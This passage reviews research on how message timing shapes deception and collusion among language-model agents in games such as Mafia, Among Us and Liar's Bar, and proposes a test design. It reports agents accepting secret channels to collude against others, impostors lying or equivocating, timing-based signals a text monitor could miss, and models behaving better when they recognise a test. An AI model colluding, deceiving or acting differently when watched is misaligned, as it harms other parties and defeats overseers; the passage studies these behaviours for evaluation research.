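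The players also cooperated more with messages, and both chose A about 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the four games, A is the cooperative choice, and two players earn more if both choose it than if neither does. This isn't collusion, because no third party loses anything in these games. But the result shows that messages help small models coordinate, which colluding agents would need to do.

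The experiment compared some talk with none. Every message was one sentence long and arrived before the choice, so the experiment can't show whether one conversation at the beginning would have worked as well, or whether later messages would have worked worse.

Messages arrived later in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), where copies of the model Gemma 3 12B played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds. Each agent chose its action, then wrote one sentence, which its partner read at the start of the next round. The program reversed 10% of the actions at random to make the players' intentions harder to infer.

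A player reads "I'm cooperating this round" only after it knows what its partner did in that round. The message cannot affect the choice it describes, but the partner can still use it to pass off a betrayal as one of the random reversals or to influence what the reader does next. Taylor and Bergen's experiment had a similar version, in which the message came too late to change the outcome, and most models lied less often in that version.

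The delay also affects how researchers should count lies. In Lorè and colleagues' experiment, a player that promises to choose A and then chooses B may have changed its mind after reading its partner's message. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' players had already chosen when they wrote their messages, so a false statement about the current round can't be explained by a change of mind, though a broken promise about the next round could be.

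Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, agents told to be honest broke none, and neutral agents given neither instruction broke 1.1%. The large gap shows that the model followed its instructions, and the neutral agents' low rate is better evidence of how it behaves without them.

Even these late messages helped honest partners. After both had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.09 when they couldn't talk. An agent could say that it wanted to start again, so its partner didn't have to guess this from actions that were sometimes reversed.

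Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game where each player could collect apples from a common orchard or clean up the waste that stops apples from growing. Here every message went to the whole group. One agent was told to deceive and the other three were told to be honest. The deceptive agent earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each honest agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43.1% of the rounds in which the deceptive agent collected apples, it had said that it was cleaning.

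The researchers think the deceiver did well partly because messages went to everyone and no specific player had to call out the lie. They also point out that honest players couldn't withhold cleaning from only the deceiver, whereas a player in the two-player game could stop cooperating with a partner that cheated. The two games differ in the number of players, the audience and the payoffs, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing public messages among four players with the two-player game's payoff structure, or private messages in the orchard, would help separate them.

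### Private channels

Collusion against other agents is easier to study when only some of them can talk privately. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give groups of agents shared tasks, such as allocating software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. The agents take turns talking for several rounds, then act. In the comparison condition, all agents use one public channel. In the main test, two agents also share a private channel, and nothing in their instructions suggests they should favour themselves.

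To measure collusion in actions, the researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have gained by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the others' average regret minus the pair's. If the others could each have gained 0.3 more and each member of the pair could have gained 0.1 more, the advantage is 0.2. A separate model rates the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

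With a private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because 11 or more would rise about a third of the time if each model were equally likely to go up or down. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The conversations' rating rose by at least one point in two models without this instruction and in 15 with it.

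Some of what Nakamura and colleagues count as unprompted collusion may be ordinary teamwork. In their example, an agent privately tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests one that suits the partner, so they don't both do the same job. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. An extra channel that everyone could read would be a fairer comparison.

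The agents' messages also predicted their actions poorly. Some pairs planned to collude and then didn't, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across models, how collusive the conversations looked had a slightly negative correlation with the advantage gained. A test based only on messages would therefore count some collusion that never happened and miss some that did.

This gap may arise partly because each task ends after the agents talk and then act. An agent that breaks a private agreement never meets its partner again, so the partner can't punish it, and the threats that worked for Cooper and Kühn's players would be empty. Nakamura and colleagues kept the tasks short to make regret easy to calculate. Repeating each task with the same partners would show whether the agents carry out more of their plans.

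In the games in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), partners meet more than once. An agent can accept or refuse a secret channel. If it accepts, it invites a partner, which can also refuse. Once the channel is open, each partner sends a message of its own choice with every action and reads the other's latest message before acting again.

| Study | When a message reaches the partner | How often agents talk | What the researchers compared |
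|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues | Before either player acts | One sentence every round | Messages and silence |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | After the action, at the start of the next round | One sentence every round | Messages and silence |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Before the agents act | Several rounds of talk, then action | A public channel with and without a private one |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | After the action, before the partner's next move | A free message with every action | A secret channel, a secret hint and neither |

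None of these studies changed when messages arrive or how often agents may send them while keeping everything else the same. Comparing one study with another doesn't help much, because they also used different models and games.

Zeng and Rudzicz first tested whether models would accept the channel. Ten of 12 models accepted it at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described it as secret and unfair to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. Both still refused when the researchers removed only the description of the advantage as unfair. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted a neutral offer that also left out the adversarial language, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also became more willing when the wording was neutral.

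Accepting the offer of a channel didn't always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 30% of its attempted alliances formed, because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. A test that gives two agents a channel without asking them would miss these refusals.

The researchers then studied actual play with four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the bluffing game Liar's Bar, players may lie about the cards they put down, and the next player can challenge them. When partners had a secret channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. Their bluffing rate rose only from 43.9% to 51.4%. Most of their advantage therefore came from not challenging each other, and measuring only the bluffing rate would have shown a small change.

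About 74% of the partners' messages contained an agreement not to challenge. They exchanged such messages throughout the game, so each could renew the agreement and see whether the other had kept it.

In another condition, two partners couldn't talk, but both received a secret hint, written by the researchers, not to challenge each other. Comparing this condition with the channel roughly shows how fixed instructions differ from free conversation. In Liar's Bar, the final scores were less equal with the channel than with the hint. On a scale where 1 means everyone scored the same, equality was 0.74 with neither, 0.69 with the hint and 0.60 with the channel.

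Free conversation may have helped because partners could tell each other which cards they held, information that no fixed hint could contain. Partners did so in about 80% of their messages. However, each condition had only three random seeds.

In the other game, Cleanup, players collect apples and clean a river. Equality was 0.94 with neither tool, 0.79 with the hint and 0.67 with the channel. Part of the difference between the hint and the channel comes from the schedule. The researchers introduced the channel in the fifth of 20 games and the hint in the tenth, and they calculated equality from the total score, so partners with a channel had about five more games in which to outscore the other players.

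## What theory says each way of talking can achieve

Some differences between formats may come from faults in particular models. For example, late speakers in Huang and Xiao's games copied earlier claims, and a better model might copy less. But timing also changes what ideal reasoners can achieve, so some differences would remain however good the models became.

### Choosing a player by adding numbers

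If the mafia give nothing away, the citizens' best plan is to vote out a random player. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, showed how they can choose one without letting the mafia rig the result:

1. Each of the R remaining players picks a random whole number from 0 to R − 1.
2. Everyone announces their number at the same moment.
3. The players add up the numbers, divide by R and take the remainder. They vote out the player whose place on the list is the remainder plus one.

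A single honest random number makes the result random, because nobody else could have predicted how much it adds to the total. As long as the citizens are the majority, they then carry out the choice with their votes.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are players 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Ben are citizens, and Carl is the mafia member. If they announce at the same time, each has a one-in-three chance of being voted out. If they announce in turn and Carl goes last, he hears Ann say 2 and Ben say 1 before he announces, so he can choose who is voted out.

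| Carl's number | Total | Remainder | Player voted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Ann |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Ben |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Carl |

Whatever Ann and Ben say, Carl can choose a number that saves him. He then kills the remaining citizen at night, so the citizens' chance of winning falls from one in three to zero. Ignoring the last number wouldn't solve the problem, because the second-to-last speaker would then control the total.

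A random speaking order reduces Carl's advantage. He speaks last in a third of games, so the citizens win two in nine games (22%). With 5 mafia among 46 players, a random order lowers the chance that the first vote hits a mafia member only from 10.9% to 9.7%. In a chat without turns, a mafia member could wait for everyone else to announce, and if one always managed to go last, the chance would be zero.

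Privacy also affects what the citizens can achieve. Without a detective, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafia is around the square root of the number of players. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) points out that the original theorem for this result fails under its stated conditions, but confirms the result with a different proof. According to Braverman and colleagues, with one detective the mafia need a fixed share of all players to have a comparable chance.

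Their analysis of the game with detectives assumes that citizens can vote anonymously and send each other secure private messages. The detectives in Huang and Xiao's games had neither, which may help explain why they made little difference.

### Committing before anyone reveals

Cryptographers call an opponent like Carl a rushing adversary. In each round, it reads the honest players' messages before it sends its own. Protocol designers often assume such an adversary because real networks rarely deliver messages at exactly the same moment.

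The standard remedy is to make everyone commit to a message before anyone reveals one. Each player combines their number with a long random string and publishes a fingerprint of the two, calculated with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. After everyone has published, the players reveal their numbers and strings, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. Without the random strings, Carl could calculate the fingerprints of all three possible numbers in this example and compare them with the published ones.

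Braverman and colleagues list this as one way to achieve simultaneous announcements. The players could also write on pads and show them together, or a trusted moderator could collect the messages and display them all at once. Huang and Xiao's program acts as this kind of moderator in their broadcast games.

Commitment has a weakness if a player can refuse to reveal. Under the rules of Braverman and colleagues, a missing number counts as 0. Suppose Carl has committed to 1 and waits for Ann and Ben to reveal. If his 1 would get him voted out, he stays silent, and the group counts a 0 and votes Ben out instead. To prevent this, the group could vote out anyone who refuses to reveal, but it would have to tell a refusal from a slow connection.

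Commitment also prevents players from reacting to each other. Suppose two players vouch for each other, and a villager asks both to explain their last vote. If both commit to their answers before seeing the other's, neither can adjust their story to fit. If the stories conflict, cross-examining the players about the conflict takes further rounds, because they have to hear each question before they can answer it. Commitment doesn't make a message true either, since partners can agree on a false story the night before and both commit to it.

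### Lotteries that neither side controls

Two people who distrust each other can toss a fair coin by each saying 0 or 1 at the same moment, with heads if the numbers match and tails if they don't. Either person can guarantee a fair toss by choosing at random, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. If the two spoke in turn, the second could choose the result after hearing the first number.

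These lotteries can also make people more willing to share information. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) studied two-player games in which one side knows more than the other. They found that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when messages don't directly affect payoffs. In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) also studied more extensive communication between an informed expert and an uninformed decision maker.

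In one example, a biased adviser knows the right budget for a project, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and wants the decision maker to spend 0.1 more than that. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and the one they want.

If the adviser can send only one message, the most it can credibly reveal is whether the right budget is below or above 0.3. The decision maker then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because when the right budget is 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The average squared error is 0.0308.

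Now suppose they meet first. The adviser says whether the right budget is below or above 0.2, and at the same moment they hold a joint lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.

| Adviser's first report | Lottery | What happens next | Budget chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Either result | The conversation ends | 0.1 |
| Above 0.2 | Succeeds | The adviser reports whether it is below or above 0.4 | 0.3 or 0.7 |
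| Above 0.2 | Fails | The conversation ends | 0.6 |

An adviser who knows that the right budget is just under 0.2 wants almost 0.3. Exaggerating could produce exactly 0.3, but if the lottery fails, the budget would be 0.6, which is too much even for the adviser. Because of this risk, the adviser does better by being honest, and the average error falls to 0.0300.

The gain is under 3%, and it requires that neither side control the lottery. If the adviser spoke last, it could exaggerate and then make the lottery succeed. If the decision maker spoke last, she would also always choose success, because she wants the extra detail, so exaggerating would again carry no risk.

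### Experts who speak in sequence

Suppose two advisers both know the right budget is 0.50, but both want 0.60. The decision maker asks them to report simultaneously and takes the lower figure. If one tells the truth, the other can't gain by lying, because a higher figure changes nothing and a lower one makes the budget worse for both. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

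If the advisers speak in turn, the first can say 0.60, knowing that the other will gladly repeat it. The lower figure is then 0.60, and the decision maker can no longer rely on the rule. Having the advisers report simultaneously prevents this only if they don't collude, since they could agree beforehand to say 0.60.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) proves that no equilibrium reveals everything when two biased experts speak publicly in sequence. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gains nothing by consulting both. If their biases are opposed, a second expert helps, and allowing a rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal everything. The earlier version (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds that a second opinion doesn't help if an expert with an extreme bias speaks last.

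People don't always behave as this theory predicts. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2019), decision makers did no better with a second adviser, whether the advisers' biases were aligned or opposed. The advisers exaggerated, and the decision makers allowed for it and learned more than the theory predicted.

Experts can hide information even if they don't care about the decision. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) studied experts who only want to appear well informed. An expert whose evidence goes against a strong consensus expects to be wrong, and so repeats the consensus.

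Some committees let their least expert members speak first so that senior members don't influence them. The Talmud describes this rule for judges in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that it can fail with four experts, A, B, C and D, whose accuracies are 5/8, 9/14, 25/34 and 5/6. Suppose they must judge a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. A, B and C have evidence of guilt, and D has evidence of innocence.

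- In the order A, B, C, D, the first two experts make the odds 3 to 1 in favour of guilt. C's evidence is worth only 2.78 to 1, so C would say "guilty" whatever it had found, and listeners learn nothing. D's evidence is worth 5 to 1 and changes the odds to 3 to 5, so the group acquits.
- In the order A, B, D, C, the odds are already 3 to 5 when C speaks. C's evidence now affects what it says, so listeners can use it. The odds become 5 to 3, and the group convicts, which is the correct decision given all the evidence.

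Averaged over the evidence the experts might have, the rule lowers the group's accuracy by about two percentage points. When there are five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order recovers all the useful information, because any two who agree outweigh a third. Agents that all run on the same model may be close to this case if each has its own evidence.

When guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, simultaneous reports reveal all the experts' evidence. But sequential talk can work better when one is more likely than the other. Suppose the chance of guilt is 70%, and two experts are right 80% and 65% of the time. If they report simultaneously, the weaker expert says "guilty" regardless of its evidence, because 65% accuracy isn't enough to overcome the 70% starting chance.

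If the stronger expert speaks first and says "innocent", the chance of guilt falls to about 37%. The weaker expert can then credibly report what it found, and its evidence can change the verdict. In *Sequential Communication*, Evans and Reiche studied a different model and found that when a decision maker consults one biased and one unbiased expert, it is always best for the decision maker if the experts speak publicly, one after the other.

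### Talking without a deadline

A group that can't act simultaneously could still choose fairly if it had a trusted mediator. Each player would privately tell the mediator what they know, and the mediator would tell each player what to do. Researchers have studied when players can get the same result by talking among themselves, even though some players may cheat.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, consider two groups of players who may depart from an agreed arrangement. Up to k players may collude for their own benefit, and up to t others may do anything, for reasons nobody else knows. An arrangement is (k, t)-robust if the colluders can't all gain by departing from it, whatever the t others do, and if the t others can't make anyone who follows it worse off.

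In synchronous talk, messages arrive in rounds with a known deadline. In asynchronous talk, every message arrives eventually, but nobody knows how long it will take. The table shows how many players (n) are needed to replace the mediator.

| Kind of talk | Condition | Smallest group with two colluders (k = 2, t = 0) | Smallest group with one of each (k = 1, t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3k + 3t | 7 | 7 |
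| Synchronous, with punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 5 | 6 |
| Asynchronous | n > 4k + 4t | 9 | 9 |
| Asynchronous, small error allowed | n > 3k + 3t | 7 | 7 |
| Asynchronous, with punishment | n > 3k + 4t | 7 | 8 |
| Asynchronous, with punishment and small error allowed | n > 2k + 3t | 5 | 6 |

Punishment means that the honest players can leave every cheater worse off than if everyone had cooperated. The conditions with punishment also require that the players know what the colluders want. A group of eight with two colluders can replace the mediator if it talks in rounds, but may need a ninth member if messages can take any length of time to arrive.

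Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, proved that the synchronous conditions can't be relaxed in general, although some games need fewer players. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved the same for the asynchronous condition, n > 4k + 4t. Cryptography can lower the requirements. For synchronous talk, n > k + t is enough if the players already have a trusted system of public keys and accept a small error.

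### Why silence looks like delay

Asynchronous talk needs more players because players can't tell whether someone is silent or slow. The difference shows up in a common way to protect a secret, which hides a number as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis and gives each player one point on the line. Any two players can find the number by combining their points, but a single point reveals nothing about it.

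If one player may cheat, the group can tell which point is false when it has four points, because the other three lie on the same line. Three points aren't enough, because each pair gives a different line and any of the points could be false.

With a deadline, four players are enough. If all of them send a point, the group can spot a false one. If one misses the deadline, that player must be the cheat, so the other three points are correct.

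Without a deadline, the same four players can get stuck. The cheat might never send a point, so the group has to be able to finish after receiving three. But the player who hasn't sent one may be honest and slow, in which case one of the three points may be false. Adding a fifth player solves the problem, because the group can then wait for four points.

The delay can also exclude honest players. Geffner and Halpern explain that the other players have to finish without the slow ones, so whoever controls the delays can choose whose information to leave out. Werewolf hunters who vote without waiting for everyone could miss the Seer's message.

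Abraham and colleagues show that the analysis has to treat the cheats and the network as a single opponent. Even if the network can't read the cheats' messages, the cheats can pass it information by varying how many empty messages they send. Similarly, a monitor that reads only the text of agents' messages could miss signals in the number or timing of those messages.

Punishing silence can also backfire. In one of Abraham and colleagues' examples, a mediator picks one of two outcomes with equal probability. Everyone earns 1 from one outcome and 2 from the other, or 1.5 on average. If the conversation stops, the honest players impose a punishment that gives everyone 1.1.

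The mediator also sends each player a hint. A player learns nothing from one hint, but two colluders can compare theirs and learn which outcome is coming. If it is the one worth 1, they stop talking and collect 1.1 instead, which raises their average to 1.55. The others can't prove the colluders are refusing to answer, because the colluders' messages might just be late. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by having the mediator tell each player almost nothing beyond what to do.

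### What language-model agents do differently

These results assume players can follow the strategy exactly. In the number game, honest players have to choose at random, but a language model may favour certain numbers. Suppose Ann and Ben each say 1 with probability 80%, and 0 or 2 with probability 10% each. Carl can predict their most likely total, so he can lower his risk from 33% to 17% by also announcing 1, even if everyone announces at the same time. Agents could avoid this by using a program to draw their numbers.

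The proof that citizens can't beat a random vote also assumes that the mafia can imitate them perfectly. In Huang and Xiao's first broadcast games, mafia members claimed to be citizens far less often than real citizens did, so the limit doesn't apply to such agents.

The thresholds for replacing a mediator depend on how many players might cheat. If all the agents run on the same model, an input that makes one cheat could make them all cheat, in which case adding copies would provide little protection. The strongest guarantees that rely on punishment also require knowing what the colluders want, which may be unclear when an agent's instructions conflict with what it learned in training.

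Theory also doesn't guarantee that agents will reach a particular equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan's cheap-talk models always have an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Language models, unlike ideal reasoners, may also react to wording or to the order of a transcript when neither adds information.

Some format effects, such as the gap between speaking last and speaking at the same time, could grow as models reason better, even if the models become no more inclined to deceive. In the number game, an ideal player in Carl's position always saves himself, but a model that adds badly may fail to use the advantage of speaking last.

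## Designing a test that separates timing from deceptiveness

None of the experiments described so far ran the same agents in all four formats: turns, broadcast, open chat and chat with interruptions. A single game could cover all four formats if everything else stayed the same and the researchers could check what the players say.

### One game in four formats

Researchers can check more in the party game Among Us than in ordinary Mafia, where they can check little beyond each player's role, because Among Us players move around a spaceship. Most are crewmates with jobs to finish, and a few are impostors who try to kill them. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game. Its program records where everyone was and can check any alibi.

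A small Mafia game could use this idea. Eight players, two of them mafia, spend each night in four rooms, and each player sees who shares its room. The mafia can kill only a player who shares a room with one of them. The claim "I was in the kitchen with Ben" is then evidence about the murder, and the program can check whether it is true.

Each day, a player may send up to three messages of at most 80 words each, the limit for a statement in Huang and Xiao's games. It may also write up to 2,000 tokens of private reasoning. The reasoning limit applies to the whole day, not to each decision, because players in an open chat make more decisions than players who wait for a turn. Players can pass in every format, and they always vote at the same time.

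| Format | When players send their three messages |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | In three rounds; everyone writes before seeing the round's other messages |
| Sequential | In three rounds; players write one at a time in a random order |
| Asynchronous | At any moment in ten minutes of simulated time; each message appears sentence by sentence |
| Asynchronous with interruption | As above, but another player can spend a message to stop the rest of one |

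The same models play the same deals of roles and rooms in every format.

### What each comparison isolates

The simultaneous and sequential games differ only in whether a player reads the current round's messages before writing. If the mafia make more false claims in the sequential games, they are probably copying or answering what they have just read. The program should draw a speaking order in the simultaneous games too, so that researchers can rule out an effect of the player list.

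Moving from sequential to asynchronous games changes three things at once: players choose when to speak, some speak more often than others, and messages can cross. To separate these effects, researchers could add what psychologists call a yoked condition. The program uses the log of a finished asynchronous game to run a new game with the same deal, calling on the same players at the same moments. The players get the same uneven schedule but can't choose it, so a difference from the asynchronous games shows the effect of choosing when to speak. A second yoked version could deliver every message before the next player starts writing, which would show the effect of crossed messages. The comparison is cleanest on the first day, because after that different players may have survived in each game.

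The last two formats both reveal messages one sentence at a time, so they differ only in the right to interrupt. Kimura and colleagues' debates did not isolate that difference. The program should also save the sentences that an interruption cut off, in case the lie was in one of them.

### Replaying the same words with different timing

In all these games, the format changes what players say as well as when they say it. Researchers can hold the words constant by replaying finished conversations with only the timing changed and asking fresh copies of the model to name the mafia. The new timing must keep each answer after its question. An accused player's denial might appear after five seconds in one version and after ninety in another. If the copies suspect the player more often in the slower version, the delay caused the added suspicion.

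Human judges could do the same task. Tanaka and colleagues replayed each game for their raters as an animated chat in real time, so that the raters could notice pauses.

To test whether timing makes a speaker lie more, which replays for listeners can't show, researchers can keep the preceding conversation fixed and have the model write the next message. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Chinese Werewolf in *Tells of a Lying Machine*. They took 200 moments at which a villager had spoken, showed six models up to eight of the preceding statements, and had each model write the next one under three prompts. The prompts changed the player's identity and goal together, so the 3,600 resulting statements can't show which of the two mattered.

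A timing version would keep the identity and goal the same and change only the timing rule. In one prompt, a mafia member must answer now. In another, it may wait, and in a third, everyone writes at the same time. This tests how the model reacts to the rule itself, apart from how the rule would have changed the conversation. It also costs little to run, because each trial needs one message instead of a whole game.

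### Wins, suspicion and false statements

AmongUs-X shows how misleading a win rate can be. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families. Before and after each discussion, every player estimated the probability that each other player was an impostor. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' estimates for it during a discussion. If their average estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the efficacy is −0.12.

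Mirakhor then rated the models on their wins in games against other models. Crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with skill at detecting impostors. Impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, and 0.47 with a score that combines kills and survival. An impostor can win without deceiving anyone by hiding until time runs out.

These correlations come from only 20 models, so the 95% interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. A moderate link between winning and deceiving is still possible, but a researcher who ranked impostors by wins would have little reason to think the top-ranked one was the best deceiver.

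When models played against copies of themselves, average deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21, meaning that discussion made crewmates more suspicious of the impostors. This doesn't prove that the models deceive badly, because the measure compares suspicion with its level before the meeting, and suspicion might have risen even more if the impostor had stayed silent. The program also checked claims against its records and added "LIE DETECTED" to listeners' prompts when it found a contradiction.

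Other parts of the software affected how often impostors lied. The program offered them a menu of cover stories and used a filter to reject statements that gave them away. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% when it was off. The models were the same, so the difference doesn't measure how willing they are to deceive.

The structure of the meeting mattered too. Players spoke in a fixed order through three stages (testimony, accusation and defence, and final arguments). Without the stages, the accuracy of ejections fell from 76.2% to 54.5%. A chart in the same thesis shows a smaller drop in the "ejection success rate", from 40.2% to 33.3%. The stages also came with instructions about what to say, so timing alone doesn't explain the drop.

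Counting false statements may miss deception, because deceivers may make few of them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2. Of the statements it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads. Only 2.2% were false statements and 0.7% were concealment, and it could not classify the rest. None of these kinds predicted who won.

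The format may have produced some of this vagueness. The program prompted every survivor to speak in each of three rounds per meeting, so an impostor that would have stayed silent in an open chat had to say something. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the greater equivocation in games with more ejections to social pressure, but those games also have more meetings and therefore more statements of every kind.

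Misleading without lying was also common in a workplace test. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents represent employees who have to divide up tasks on Slack. Two of the employees privately refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed them, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims. Another 66 made no specific false claim but presented a true consideration as if it were their real reason, so a lie rate would have missed them.

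A player's role is a poor substitute for checking each statement. Cui and colleagues compared 1,394 statements by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers and found that the werewolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty. They warn that these differences don't identify lies, because werewolves sometimes state facts and villagers make mistakes. Their strongest sign of emotional language depended almost entirely on one Chinese word, *tai* ("too").

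The proposed game should therefore record false claims about rooms, misleading true statements, the change in suspicion during the day, and the votes. Wins can be the lowest priority. A false claim should count as a possible lie only if the player had seen the truth before making it. Judges who rate misleading statements shouldn't be told the format, although they may be able to infer it from the transcript. In the asynchronous games, the program can ask copies of the players for their suspicions at fixed times.

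The citizens' false claims provide a baseline. Suppose the share of the mafia's messages that contain false claims rises from 30% when players take turns to 40% in the open chat, and the citizens' share rises from 5% to 15%. Both rise by ten percentage points, so the open chat probably caused more mistakes rather than more lying.

### How many games it takes

The number of games depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the win rates in two formats. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each format needs about

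n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 70% rate from a 60% rate takes about 350 games per format (7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01), or 1,400 for all four formats. Distinguishing 70% from 29% takes only about 20 games per format.

The larger gap comes from Huang and Xiao's games with 46 players, in which citizens won 70% of the time with broadcast and 29% in silence. That result compares talking with not talking. The difference between two ways of talking is likely to be smaller, and an experiment with 20 games per format would probably miss it.

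The table shows the highest win rate that published sample sizes could reliably distinguish from 70%, if researchers used them to compare two conditions.

| Study | Games per condition | Highest win rate distinguishable from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mirakhor, closed models | 15 | 25% |
| Mirakhor, open models | 30 | 36% |
| Tanaka and colleagues | 30 | 36% |
| Milkowski and Weninger | 100 | 51% |
| Huang and Xiao | 120 to 180 | 53% to 56% |
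| Proposed game | 350 | 60% |

Most of these studies had other aims, and some pooled many conditions, so the table isn't a criticism of their main results. Using the same deals in every format would somewhat reduce the number of games required for the proposed test. If results from the same deal had a correlation of 0.2 across formats, about 280 games per format would be enough, instead of 350. Testing three planned comparisons instead of one, with a standard correction, would raise the number from 350 to about 470.

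Counting statements takes fewer games. By the same formula, distinguishing a false-claim rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 350 mafia statements per format if the statements are independent, which statements from the same game usually aren't. With 12 mafia statements per game and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2, to about 1,130 statements, or 95 games, per format.

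### The case for strict turns

Researchers have good reasons to use strict turns. Anyone can rerun a turn-based game in the same order. In a real-time chat, a model on a fast server can answer an accusation before a model on a slow server has finished reading it, so the deception score would partly measure server speed. Turns also give every player the same chance to speak, so a model that writes many messages can't crowd out one that writes few.

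Turn-taking also makes it easier for a judge to tell what a speaker was answering and whether it had the facts, because the speaker had been shown everything above its statement in the transcript. To tell this in an open chat, the judge needs a separate record of what each player had read before speaking.

Strict turns also require far fewer model calls. If eight players send three messages each, a turn-based day takes 24 calls. In an open chat where each message prompts the other seven players to decide whether to reply, the same day takes 24 calls to write the messages and 168 to make those decisions, for a total of 192. If a developer's agents will take turns in deployment, an asynchronous test uses these extra calls to measure behavior under timing conditions the agents won't face.

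An asynchronous test can keep much of this if it runs on a simulated clock. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests an agent in an imitation workplace, the clock advances only when the agent makes a call, and each turn of thinking adds 30 seconds. The working day therefore doesn't depend on the speed of the model or the machine. *DynaWeave* (2026) similarly gives each action a fixed duration.

The clock in CoworkerBench can't represent colleagues who talk among themselves without the agent. Mafia requires such conversations, so the program would have to keep a separate time for each player and always handle the earliest event next. Suppose Ann starts writing at 0:10 and the program allots eight seconds for her message. If a message from Ben arrives at 0:14, Ann can't read it until 0:18. The log shows that she hadn't read it when she wrote, so researchers can attribute her failure to address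 it to timing rather than deceptiveness. They can also replay the logged schedule with another model playing Ann.

Agents with identical rules might all start writing at the same instant. Tanaka and colleagues avoided this by adding a small random variation to when each agent reacted to a pause. The test is just as repeatable with this variation if the program saves the random numbers. The wording of the messages may still differ between runs, as it may when agents take turns.

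Every player can also have the same message limit and the same opportunities to decide whether to speak. But requiring them to speak equally often would remove the silence that the test is meant to measure.

The number of model calls is harder to reduce. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents over weeks of replayed events, skips ahead when an agent chooses to sleep, so waiting uses no calls. The proposed game could do the same, but it would still need many more decisions than a game with turns. A sensible compromise is to screen many models with strict turns and run the other formats on a few of them.

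*The Agent Board* (2026), which proposes a system for coordinating agents, warns that a simulated clock may hide behaviour that appears only with real delays. Running a small set of games in real time would show whether the results change.

### Whether the format gives the test away

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes checking this by editing a model's reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested increased the model's covert behaviour, and adding them reduced it. If fixed turns make a test easier to recognise, the lie rate under them could be low because the model recognises the test.

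Several studies from 2026 show that artificial features matter, but "format" in these studies refers to something other than turns. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to tell tests from real use. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, such as multiple choice, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on data in which layout and purpose varied independently made this mistake only 7.2% of the time, so the first probe had mostly learned to recognise the layout. The experiment used one model with eight billion parameters and didn't examine the model's behaviour.

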